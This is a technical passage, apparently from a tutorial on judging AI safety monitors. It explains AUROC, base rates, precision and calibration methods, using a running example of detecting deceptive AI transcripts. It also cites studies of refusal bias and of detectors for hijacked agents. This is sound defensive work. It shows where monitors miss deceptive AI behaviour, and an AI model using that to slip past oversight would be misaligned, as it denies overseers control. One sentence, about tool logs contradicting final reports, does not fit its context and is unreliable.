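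For Detector B, a deceptive transcript outscores an honest one with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and they tie with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75 for Detector B. For Detector A it is 0.5. Replacing B's scores with 40% and 4.7% changes neither the ROC curve nor the area under it. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, so it contains no information about calibration.

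### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory summarises a detector with one number for how far apart the two distributions are and another for where the threshold lies. The standard model assumes that both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between their means in units of that standard deviation:

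d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

The criterion is the position of the threshold. Landy measures it from the harmless mean, and other authors from the midpoint between the two means, so published values are not always comparable. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z for its inverse. With the midpoint convention, one detection rate H and one false-alarm rate F are enough to estimate both quantities:

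d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the detector is biased against flagging. Moving the threshold changes c and shifts the detector along its ROC curve, while d′ determines which curve it is on.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used the distinction to study refusals. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a detection and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, and tested 13 language models under eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, and the average criterion fell from 0.55 to 0.30. The prompts had a much smaller effect on sensitivity. Partial η², a measure of effect size, was 0.29 for the criterion and 0.08 for d′. More specific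 instructions also increased refusals without reliably improving the separation of safe from unsafe requests. The three proprietary models were tested on at most 30 requests each, so their individual figures are rough. If a model refuses more harmful requests after a prompt change, its operator therefore needs to check its refusals of harmless ones before concluding that it has become better at telling them apart.

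The best criterion depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error. Landy derives it by maximising expected value. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is to flag a case when

L(s) ≥ (1 − π) / π × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive and d′ is 2. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the monitor should flag a transcript only when the likelihood ratio reaches 999. That puts the threshold about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean score for harmless transcripts, where the monitor catches 0.7% of deceptive ones. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio drops to 1 and, with d′ still at 2, the monitor catches 84% of deceptive transcripts and flags 16% of harmless ones.

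### The equal-variance normal case

In the standard model, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so a single threshold is the best rule at every false-alarm rate. The model also gives AUROC a simple formula. Measure scores in standard deviations, and subtract a random harmless score from a random harmful one. The difference is normal with mean d′ and variance 2, and AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

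AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

*Represented but misread* (2026) inverts this formula to get d′ from AUROC when measuring how well language models recognise AI-written text. At a false-alarm rate α, the detection rate is Φ(d′ − z(1 − α)). For α = 1%, z(1 − α) is 2.33.

| d′ | AUROC | Detection at 10% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 39% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 76% | 37% | 14% |
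| 3 | 0.98 | 96% | 75% | 46% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can catch three-quarters of harmful cases at a 10% false-alarm rate but miss almost two-thirds of them at 1%. Monitors that check large volumes of mostly harmless traffic have to work at false-alarm rates of around 1% or lower.

### What AUROC can hide at strict thresholds

False-alarm rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the ROC plot's horizontal axis, so a detector's performance there contributes at most 0.01 to its AUROC. The rest of the area comes from thresholds that a monitor limited to a 1% false-alarm rate will never use.

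Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently within the budget. Keep the harmless scores normal with a standard deviation of 1, but let the harmful scores have a different spread, and choose their mean so that AUROC stays at 0.92:

| Standard deviation of harmful scores | Mean of harmful scores | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 7% | 98% |
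| 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% | 93% |
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.92 | 66% | 91% |

A strict threshold catches many harmful cases when their scores are widely spread, because many of those scores lie far above almost every harmless score. When harmful scores are bunched together, most lie above the typical harmless score but few exceed the highest ones. The ROC curves therefore cross, and the best detector at a 1% false positive rate is the worst at 30%. Landy notes that if harmful scores vary more than harmless ones, extremely low scores are also more common among harmful cases, so the best rule flags both ends of the scale.

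Language model scores can have unequal spreads. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions, with a correct answer as the target and the answer's average log-probability as the score. When the distributions are normal, converting both rates with z makes the ROC curve a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation without the target divided by the standard deviation with it. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52, close to the last row of the table. Correct answers are a different target from harm, so these numbers do not apply to safety classifiers, but they are a reason not to calculate a detection rate from an AUROC with the equal-variance formula.

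Fitted indices can also mislead. In one of Cacioli's comparisons, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads was higher for Mistral-7B-Instruct than for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (1.97 against 1.39), but AUROC was higher for Llama (0.77 against 0.71). Cacioli cautions that the Mistral estimate depends heavily on how the scores are binned. In a simpler case, Detector B's rates of 60% and 10% imply a d′ of 1.53 and, under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.86. Its actual AUROC is 0.75, because its scores take only two values and are far from normally distributed.

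A detector with a higher AUROC can perform worse at strict thresholds. Detectors F and G from the previous section have AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.69. F's only informative threshold has a false-alarm rate of 33%, and G's has a rate of 1.1%, so an operator who can accept a rate of at most 2% can use G's threshold but not F's.

Gao measured the gap on activation monitors, each combined with text features. A monitor that detects high-stakes inputs reached an AUROC of 0.957, and another that predicts whether a model will refuse a request reached 0.935. With thresholds set on separate data to allow a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, they detected 64% and 72% of their targets, respectively. Part of the shortfall arose because the thresholds were stricter than the 5% limit required, as the false-alarm rates on the test data were only 0.7% and 2.4%.

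Gao also trained an activations-only version of the refusal monitor to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-alarm budget rose from 78% to 81%, and false alarms fell. Gao had already seen results on this test set, and a similar attempt at the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions than that this kind of training helps.

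AUROC also doesn't measure how hard it is to choose a threshold. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, compared 11 methods for judging whether generated text is faithful to its source. ANLI ranked first by average AUROC, with 81.5 out of 100, and Q2 ranked third with 80.7. When Opitz set each method's threshold using other datasets, as a user with new data would have to, Q2 ranked first with an accuracy of 75.0% and ANLI second with 74.0%. The margins are small, but some methods moved much further on individual datasets.

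### When harmful cases are rare

The detection rate, the false-alarm rate, d′ and AUROC do not depend on the base rate, but precision does. Suppose a monitor with a d′ of 2 checks 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which are deceptive, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches about 37 of the 100 and raises 999 false alarms among the 99,900 honest transcripts. Precision is 37 / (37 + 999), or 3.6%, so reviewers who check the flagged transcripts read about 27 honest ones for every deceptive one.

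Better detection alone does not solve this. With a d′ of 3, the monitor catches 75 and precision is 7%. A monitor that caught all 100 at the same false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only 9%. Dividing true alarms by false ones shows why:

true alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The first factor here is 1/999, so for half of the flags to be correct, the detection rate must be 999 times the false-alarm rate. A monitor with a d′ of 2 reaches that ratio only at a threshold so strict that it catches one or two of the 100 deceptive transcripts.

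Benchmarks rarely reveal this problem because attacks are common in them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviews 11 evaluations of systems that look for compromised or anomalous agents in records of their actions. In test sets that mixed normal cases with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper also tests its own detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879 and, at a threshold fixed on training data, caught 77% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 19%. If 2% of cases were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for every true one. A sequence model with an AUROC of 0.936 would reach 24% precision at the same attack rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks.

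The mix of harmless cases mattered as much. The first detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless records and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all harmless records were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. Recalculating precision for a new base rate assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same, but that rate will change if real traffic contains a different mix of harmless cases from the test set.

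### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold moves. The area under this curve, often computed as average precision, runs up to 1 for a perfect detector. But its chance level is the base rate, not 0.5. A score unrelated to harm flags the same share r of harmful and harmless cases at any threshold, so

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)r) = π

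The curve is a horizontal line at height π, so the area beneath it is also π. Abbasi and colleagues confirmed this with 2,000 random scorers, whose average area was 0.022 at a 2% attack rate. Estimates from finite samples can lie slightly above the theoretical value.

A precision-recall area of 0.23 is therefore poor on a balanced test set but more than ten times the chance level when 2% of cases are attacks. Abbasi and colleagues' detector, which had an AUROC of 0.879, achieved an area of 0.23 at that rate. The same detector, unchanged, had an area of 0.52 when 10% of cases were attacks. For the normal model with a d′ of 2, AUROC is 0.92 at every base rate, but the precision-recall area falls from about 0.92 when half the cases are harmful to 0.06 when one in 1,000 is. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, shows the same contrast for a simulated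 rare class, with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

At a fixed base rate, each point on the ROC curve corresponds to one on the precision-recall curve, so the two curves contain the same information, but the areas under them weight it differently. *Resolving power* (2023) reports a result by Davis and Goadrich that the two areas rank a pair of classifiers in the same order if one classifier's curve is better throughout, but may disagree if the curves cross. When they disagree, the precision-recall area is higher for the classifier that does better at low false-alarm rates. For example, detector F has a higher AUROC than detector G, but its average precision is 0.25 against 0.38 for G.

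That emphasis suits monitoring, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common advice to prefer the precision-recall area whenever one class is rare. The area's dependence on the base rate is useful in some contexts and not others, and someone who cares about recall should measure it directly. The precision-recall area also averages over thresholds that an operator will not use. A monitor with a fixed limit on false alarms should be judged by its detection rate at that limit and the precision this implies at a realistic base rate. If reviewers' time is the constraint, precision among the top-ranked cases is a more direct measure. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that 67% of the ten most suspicious respondents had used AI when half of all respondents did, but only 29% when one in 20 did.

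## How post-hoc calibration methods work

Replacing Detector B's scores of 90% and 30% with 40% and 4.7% calibrates the detector. These replacements were easy to find because the detector gives only two scores and every transcript in the example has a label. A real classifier may give a different score to almost every case, and its operator has labels for only a sample. Post-hoc calibration methods use that sample, called the calibration set, to fit a function g that converts any score s into a new score g(s), without changing the classifier itself.

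Several of these methods are simplest on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% have logits of −2.2, 0 and 2.2. For a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the logit of the score is the difference between the model's raw values for the two words, which are also called logits.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a slope a and adds an intercept b:

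logit(g(s)) = a × logit(s) + b

The values of a and b are those that minimise log loss on the calibration set, so the fit is a logistic regression with a single input. John Platt proposed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores are distances from a decision boundary, not probabilities. For these scores, the distance replaces logit(s) in the formula, as Silva Filho and colleagues explain.

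For Detector B, a slope of 0.855 and an intercept of −2.28 turn 90% into 40% and 30% into 4.7%. Platt scaling can always match the observed frequencies at two scores because it has two parameters. With many different scores, it works well only if the logits of the observed frequencies are close to a linear function of the logits of the scores.

A common mistake in Platt scaling is to put the probability s into the formula where logit(s) belongs. The resulting curve is always S-shaped and cannot leave scores unchanged, so it damages scores that were already calibrated. It also fails on overconfident scores, which need to move towards the middle. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 13 image-classification experiments. Platt scaling lowered the Brier loss by an average of 0.034 when applied to logits and 0.011 when applied to probabilities.

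### When Platt scaling is exact

In the equal-variance normal model, Platt scaling gives exactly the right answer. Measure the score s in standard deviations above the harmless mean, so that harmless scores have mean 0 and harmful scores have mean d′. The likelihood ratio is

L(s) = e^(−(s − d′)²/2) / e^(−s²/2) = e^(d′s − d′²/2)

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm are the base-rate odds multiplied by L(s). Taking logarithms gives the calibrated score C:

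logit(C) = d′s − d′²/2 + logit(π)

This is Platt scaling with slope d′ and intercept −d′²/2 + logit(π), applied to the raw score. The base rate π affects only the intercept. With a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 10%, a score of 2, the average for harmful cases, corresponds to a 45% chance of harm, and a score of 0 corresponds to 1.5%.

If harmful scores have a different standard deviation σ, the exact formula also contains the term ½(1 − 1/σ²)s². Quadratic scaling, one of the methods in *CalArena*, adds a squared term to Platt scaling for this reason. The squared term can change the order of cases, because the calibrated probability may fall and then rise as the score increases. For example, when harmful scores have a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2, the calibrated probability is lowest at a score of −1.05 and is higher on either side.

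### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, a positive divisor T:

logit(g(s)) = logit(s) / T

A T above 1 moves scores towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. A score of exactly 50% does not change. The fit again minimises log loss. With more than two classes, the method divides the raw value for every class by the same T.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made temperature scaling popular in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the neural networks of the time were usually overconfident, and suggested that this was because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the network's confidence in its predicted class from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix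 scaling, a generalisation of Platt scaling that had about 10,000 parameters in this case, overfitted the calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds by a single number, T, which cannot correct scores that are all too high. Detector B's 90% should be 40%, but no positive T can move a score across 50%. The T that minimises Detector B's log loss is 0.91, which changes 90% to 92% and 30% to 28%. The higher score becomes less accurate, but the improvement on the 850 low-scoring transcripts slightly outweighs this, so log loss falls from 0.551 to 0.550.

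*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure in classifiers that predict which telephone customers will cancel their contracts. The classifiers were ensembles of decision trees trained with extra weight on the rarer class, and their scores clustered in two groups. Temperature scaling did not correct the scores, but Platt scaling halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated models. Giving a class extra weight acts much like raising its base rate, so the correction needs an intercept.

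### Beta calibration

Beta calibration, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach introduced in 2017, has three parameters:

logit(g(s)) = a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s) + c

Beta calibration converts a score s between 0 and 1 into a probability whose log-odds are a ln(s) − b ln(1 − s) + c, where a, b and c are fitted to labeled data. It is exact if the scores follow one beta distribution among harmful cases and another among harmless cases. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on logits, and setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 leaves the scores unchanged. Letting a and b differ allows different corrections at the two ends of the scale. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, for example, a score of 1% stays at about 1%, but 99% falls to 91%.

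The fit minimises log loss, normally with a and b restricted to non-negative values so that the curve never decreases. Three parameters still allow only a limited set of curves. Silva Filho and colleagues suggest that a method without a fixed formula may be better for a classifier that is overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others.

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of calibration cases in its bin that contain the target. It does not assume a formula for the curve that maps scores to probabilities. The bins may have equal widths, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or hold equal numbers of cases. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed the method in 2001.

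Histogram binning gives all the cases in a bin the same score, so it discards any information in their original order. With ten bins, thousands of different scores become at most ten. Narrower bins preserve more of the order but contain fewer cases, which makes their frequencies noisier. This noise can reverse the order of two bins. If the true frequencies in neighbouring bins are 10% and 15%, and each bin contains 20 calibration cases, the lower bin has a 23% chance of getting the higher frequency.

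*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) shows how to balance the two problems when every bin holds the same number of cases. With B bins and n calibration cases, the paper's bound on the squared calibration error grows roughly as B/n, while its bound on the loss of resolution shrinks as 1/B². The best number of bins is then proportional to the cube root of n, so it only doubles when there is eight times as much data.

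Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, combined curve fitting with binning. Their method fits a curve, as Platt scaling does, and then replaces every score in a bin with the curve's average value in that bin. Like histogram binning, this produces ties. The curve's values vary less within a bin than the 0 and 1 labels do, so their averages are less noisy. With B bins, histogram binning needs a number of cases proportional to B/ε² to reach a calibration error of ε, while the combined method needs about 1/ε² + B.

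### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It finds the non-decreasing function of the score with the lowest Brier loss on the calibration set. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, published in 1955, computes this function. It sorts the cases by score and starts with each case as its own group, with the case's label as the group's value. Wherever a group's value is higher than the next group's, it merges the two and sets the new group's value to the average of their labels. It repeats this until no value is higher than the next.

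The following run uses eight cases, with a label of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

| Score | Label | After one merger | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The harmful case at 0.20 scores below the harmless case at 0.35, so the algorithm merges them at their average label, 1/2. The next case, at 0.40, has a label of 0, which is lower than 1/2, so it joins the group and the average drops to 1/3. The cases at 0.55 and 0.70 then merge at 1/2, which reduces the eight original scores to four distinct values.

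Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve but needs more data than a two-parameter formula. If the true frequencies fall anywhere as the score rises, it can only flatten that stretch. It also tends to give scores of exactly 0 and 1 at the ends, where a single mistake makes log loss infinite. Software often replaces these values with numbers slightly above 0 or below 1. Even so, across 832 experiments on tabular data in *CalArena*, isotonic regression lowered the average Brier loss by 0.002 but raised the average log loss by 0.16. Centred isotonic regression removes most of the tied scores by placing each tied group's frequency at the group's average score and drawing straight lines between these points.

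Venn–Abers predictors run isotonic regression twice for every new case. They add the case to the calibration set once with label 0 and once with label 1, which gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁. The gap between them shows how much the case's unknown label could change the estimate. If the user needs a single number, the standard choice is p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). With p₀ = 30% and p₁ = 40%, this is 36%.

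### Correcting for a new base rate

A map fitted at one base rate gives wrong probabilities at another. If harm made up a share π of the calibration set and makes up a share π′ of the traffic that the classifier now monitors, the correction adds a constant to the logit of the calibrated score:

logit(new score) = logit(old score) + logit(π′) − logit(π)

When only the base rate changes, Bayes' rule shifts the log-odds of every calibrated score by the same amount. If the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, we subtract 2.40 from the log-odds of recalibrated Detector B's scores, so its 40% becomes 5.7% and its 4.7% becomes 0.45%. The 5.7% is also the precision of the detector's flags at the new base rate.

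The correction needs no new labels, only an estimate of the new base rate, but it assumes that the distribution of scores within each class has stayed the same. Statisticians call the same assumption label shift when it applies to inputs instead of scores. A larger share of hard negatives, like those that Abbasi and colleagues tested, would violate this assumption by making high scores more common among harmless cases. An operator can partly check the assumption without labels, because if it holds, the average corrected score on new traffic should equal the new base rate.

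Tasche (2025) points out in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* that many different maps give scores with the right average. The simplest multiplies every probability by the same factor. But if the average has to rise from 10% to 30%, this turns a score of 40% into 120%. Capping such scores at 100% creates ties at the top, where distinguishing cases matters most. Adding a constant to the logit avoids both problems. Under label shift, it also leaves AUROC the same as before the base rate changed.

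If some labels from the new setting are available, Sun and colleagues recommend fitting the calibration map on the plentiful old data and using the new labels only to correct for the shift. According to their bounds, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 10 times as many new labels with this method, and about 32 times as many with histogram binning fitted on the new labels alone.

### Contextual and batch calibration

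Contextual calibration removes the bias that a language model shows on an empty input such as "N/A". It divides the probability of each class by the probability that the class received for that input, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two classes, this also adds a constant to the logit. If s₀ is the score for the empty input, then

logit(g(s)) = logit(s) − logit(s₀)

For example, if the empty input scores 80%, a score of 95% becomes 83%. Batch calibration uses the same formula but sets s₀ to the average score over a batch of real inputs.

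Neither method uses labels, and both can make good scores worse. The average score of recalibrated Detector B is 10%, which is the correct base rate. Batch calibration treats that average as a bias towards "not deceptive" and removes it, which raises scores of 40% to 86% and scores of 4.7% to 31%. The results are close to the detector's original, badly calibrated scores. The method in effect assumes that both classes are equally common, which is rarely true of the traffic a safety monitor scores. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found contextual calibration useful for guard models when no labelled validation set was available.

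The constant depends on the prompt. If an operator uses one prompt for coding tasks and another for medical questions, the two groups of cases receive different constants, and cases from one group can move above cases from the other in the ranking. The same can happen between batches.

### Effects on the order of cases

A strictly increasing map keeps every pair of cases in the same order. Other maps can create ties or reverse pairs, and this determines what recalibration can do to detection. For two classes, the methods compare as follows:

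| Method | What it estimates | Effect on order |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Slope and intercept | Strictly increasing if the slope is positive |
| Temperature scaling | One divisor | Strictly increasing |
| Beta calibration | Three coefficients | Strictly increasing if a and b are positive |
| Quadratic scaling | Three coefficients | Can reorder cases |
| Histogram binning | One frequency per bin | Creates ties and can reorder cases |
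| Isotonic regression | Groups and their frequencies | Creates ties but reverses no pair |
| Venn–Abers | Two isotonic fits per new case | Creates ties but reverses no pair |
| Base-rate correction | New base rate | Strictly increasing |
| Contextual calibration | Score of an empty input | Strictly increasing for one fixed prompt |
| Batch calibration | Average score of a batch | Strictly increasing within a batch |

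With more than two classes, software often calibrates each class separately and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues note that the final score for a class then also depends on the scores of the other classes, so the order of cases can change even if every separate map is strictly increasing.

### Why the map needs its own data

The calibration set should contain no cases from the classifier's training data. If a neural network has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, its high confidence on them appears justified. A calibration map fitted to those examples would leave the confidence high or even raise it, although the network makes more mistakes on new cases.

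Testing the map requires a third set of labelled cases, separate from those used to train the classifier and fit the map. In the eight-case example, isotonic regression lowers the Brier loss from 0.208 to 0.146 and raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.84, but these figures are measured on the same cases whose labels determined the groups, so they give no reason to expect an improvement on new cases. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues divided the labelled images they had kept out of training into 20,000 for fitting Platt scaling, 5,000 for choosing bins and 25,000 for measuring the remaining error.

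### Measuring calibration from a sample

ECE can be too high or too low, depending on the bins and the number of cases. It is too high when bins contain few cases, because observed frequencies then differ from true ones by chance, and ECE includes these chance differences. In a bin of m cases with a true frequency f, the average difference due to chance is about 0.8 × √(f(1 − f)/m). For a perfectly calibrated classifier with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected ECE with 15 equal-width bins is about 0.085 on 200 test cases and about 0.009 on 20,000. In simulations, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*).

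Wide bins can make ECE too low, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half the cases in a bin score 45% and are harmful 55% of the time, and the other half score 55% and are harmful 45% of the time. Every score is wrong by ten points, but both the average score and the observed frequency are 50%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. Kumar and colleagues proved that for any set of bins there are cases where the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an image classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling, the measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

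More bins help only if there are enough cases to fill them. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026), once the bins are narrow enough to reveal a given amount of miscalibration, quadrupling their number halves the signal-to-noise ratio. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of the binned estimate disappears in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

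The placement of bins also affects the estimate of calibration error. When harm is rare, most scores may lie near zero, and bins of equal width put almost all of them together. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates. They also proposed choosing the number of bins by adding more for as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next. When they used calibration error to choose between histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression for ten image classifiers, the usual ECE led them to the best method for three classifiers, and their version for seven. They identified the best method from smooth curves fitted to the data, so the comparison depends on how well those curves fit.

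*V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a fitted recalibration function and measures how far that function moves the scores. When the method estimates the average absolute error, bias comes only from cases that the function moves in the wrong direction, for example by raising a score that is already too high.

### Benchmarks of calibration methods

*CalArena* compares these methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. Its largest set of two-class problems combines eight types of model with 104 datasets. The average improvements there, with negative numbers for deterioration, were:

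| Method | Fall in Brier loss | Fall in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0092 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0097 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.0030 | 0.0075 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.0067 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0181 |
| Histogram binning, equal numbers | −0.0044 | 0.0244 |

Histogram binning ranked first of 20 entries on ECE but last on Brier loss, behind even the uncorrected scores, partly because ECE does not measure the information lost inside a bin. Berta and colleagues add that binned estimates of calibration error favour methods that use bins, and they rank methods by Brier loss instead. The leading methods in the table differ much less from each other than results vary between datasets. However, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration beat other methods most often across all three sets of two-class problems.

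*CalArena* does not report AUROC, but Manokhin and Grønhaug measured it before and after recalibration in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026). They trained 21 types of classifier on two-class tabular problems and applied five calibration methods. Venn–Abers lowered log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. The effects varied widely between models. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, an older and simpler method, but raised log loss for CatBoost, one of the strongest classifiers in the study.

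AUROC hardly changed. On average, it rose by 0.062% with beta calibration and fell by less than 1% with each of the other four methods, and every method lowered it more often than it raised it. These changes reflect the smaller training set as well as the calibration maps, because Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration set out of the training data, so the recalibrated classifiers learned from fewer examples than the originals. A strictly increasing beta map cannot change AUROC, so the average gain probably came from retraining the classifier on different data.

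## Why a function of the score adds no detection, and the apparent exceptions

A short proof explains why recalibration hardly changed AUROC in Manokhin and Grønhaug's experiments. Recalibration computes a new number g(S) from a score S alone. Two cases with the same S therefore get the same g(S), and anyone who knows S and g can compute g(S).

### Every rule on the new score is a rule on the old one

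Suppose an operator flags a case whenever its recalibrated score lies in some set of values A, such as everything above 20%. The operator could flag exactly the same cases from the original scores, by collecting all the values of S that g sends into A:

g(S) ∈ A exactly when S ∈ g⁻¹(A)

For Detector B, flagging recalibrated scores above 20% selects the 150 transcripts that originally scored 90%. Randomized rules add no detection either, because the operator can compute g(S) from S and then apply the same randomized rule. Every pair of detection and false-alarm rates achievable with g(S) is therefore also achievable with S.

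The labels in the calibration set provide information that the classifier lacked, but they are used only to choose g. Once g is fixed, its only input for a new transcript is that transcript's score, so the labels don't create an exception.

If g is strictly increasing, flagging cases whose original score S is above t selects the same cases as flagging those whose recalibrated score g(S) is above g(t). The two scores therefore have the same ROC curve, the same AUROC, and the same detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) lists this invariance among the key properties of ROC analysis. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a version for maps with flat stretches, like those of isotonic regression. Every threshold on g(S) still selects the same cases as some threshold on S, but the flat stretches create ties,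 so some thresholds on S no longer have an equivalent on g(S).

### The best curve that a score allows

Maps that change the order of cases can change the ROC curve, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma limits how far they can raise it. A rule based on g(S) is also a rule based on S, so the ROC curve of g(S) cannot rise above that of the likelihood ratio L(S). The perfectly calibrated score C puts cases in the same order as L(S), so its ROC curve reaches this limit. Detector B's ROC curve reached the limit before calibration, because its higher score also has the higher likelihood ratio.

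The same argument works with the classifier's whole input X in place of S. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* uses it to prove that no score computed from X has an ROC curve above that of the true probability Q = P(Y = 1 | X). *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) also concludes that Q has the highest possible AUROC.

Recalibration can thus raise the curve of a badly ordered score to that of C, but only a different classifier can get closer to the curve of Q. For Detector B, the AUROC is 0.75 for C and 0.77 for Q, which accounts for contradictions between tool logs and final reports. The gap is much larger at strict thresholds, as in the earlier comparison of 3.3% and 45% detection.

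### The data-processing inequality

Information theory gives a version of the proof that does not mention flags or thresholds. The mutual information I(Y; S) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the target from learning the score:

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H(Y) is the entropy of the target before anyone sees the score, and H(Y | S) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. The data-processing inequality states that

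I(Y; g(S)) ≤ I(Y; S)

To prove it, write the information in S and g(S) together in two ways:

I(Y; S, g(S)) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; g(S) | S)

I(Y; S, g(S)) = I(Y; g(S)) + I(Y; S | g(S))

The last term of the first line is zero, because someone who knows S learns nothing more from g(S). Equating the two lines gives

I(Y; S) = I(Y; g(S)) + I(Y; S | g(S))

The inequality follows because mutual information is never negative. The last term is the information g discards. It is zero if g merges only scores with the same calibrated value, and in particular if g is strictly increasing.

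For the two-detector example, the entropy of the target is 0.325 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The information about deception is as follows:

| Source | Information about deception |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.105 nats |
| Detector B's scores, 90% and 30% | 0.063 nats |
| Recalibrated scores, 40% and 4.7% | 0.063 nats |
| Both scores replaced with 10% | 0 |

A function of B's score could produce any of the last three rows, and none exceeds 0.063. The missing 0.042 nats are the grouping loss under log loss.

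### How much the loss can fall

Recalibration can still greatly lower the Brier score or log loss, but only by removing calibration loss. In their work on early stopping, Berta and colleagues proved that no function of the score can bring the expected loss below the refinement loss, and that for strictly proper scoring rules only the calibrated score C reaches it.

Any other function g gives a higher loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the excess as E[d(g(S), C)], the average divergence between the new scores and the calibrated ones. For example, subtracting 29 percentage points from B's scores left a Brier loss of 0.082, compared with 0.074 for the calibrated scores. The excess of 0.008 is the mean squared distance between the new scores of 61% and 1% and the calibrated scores of 40% and 4.7%.

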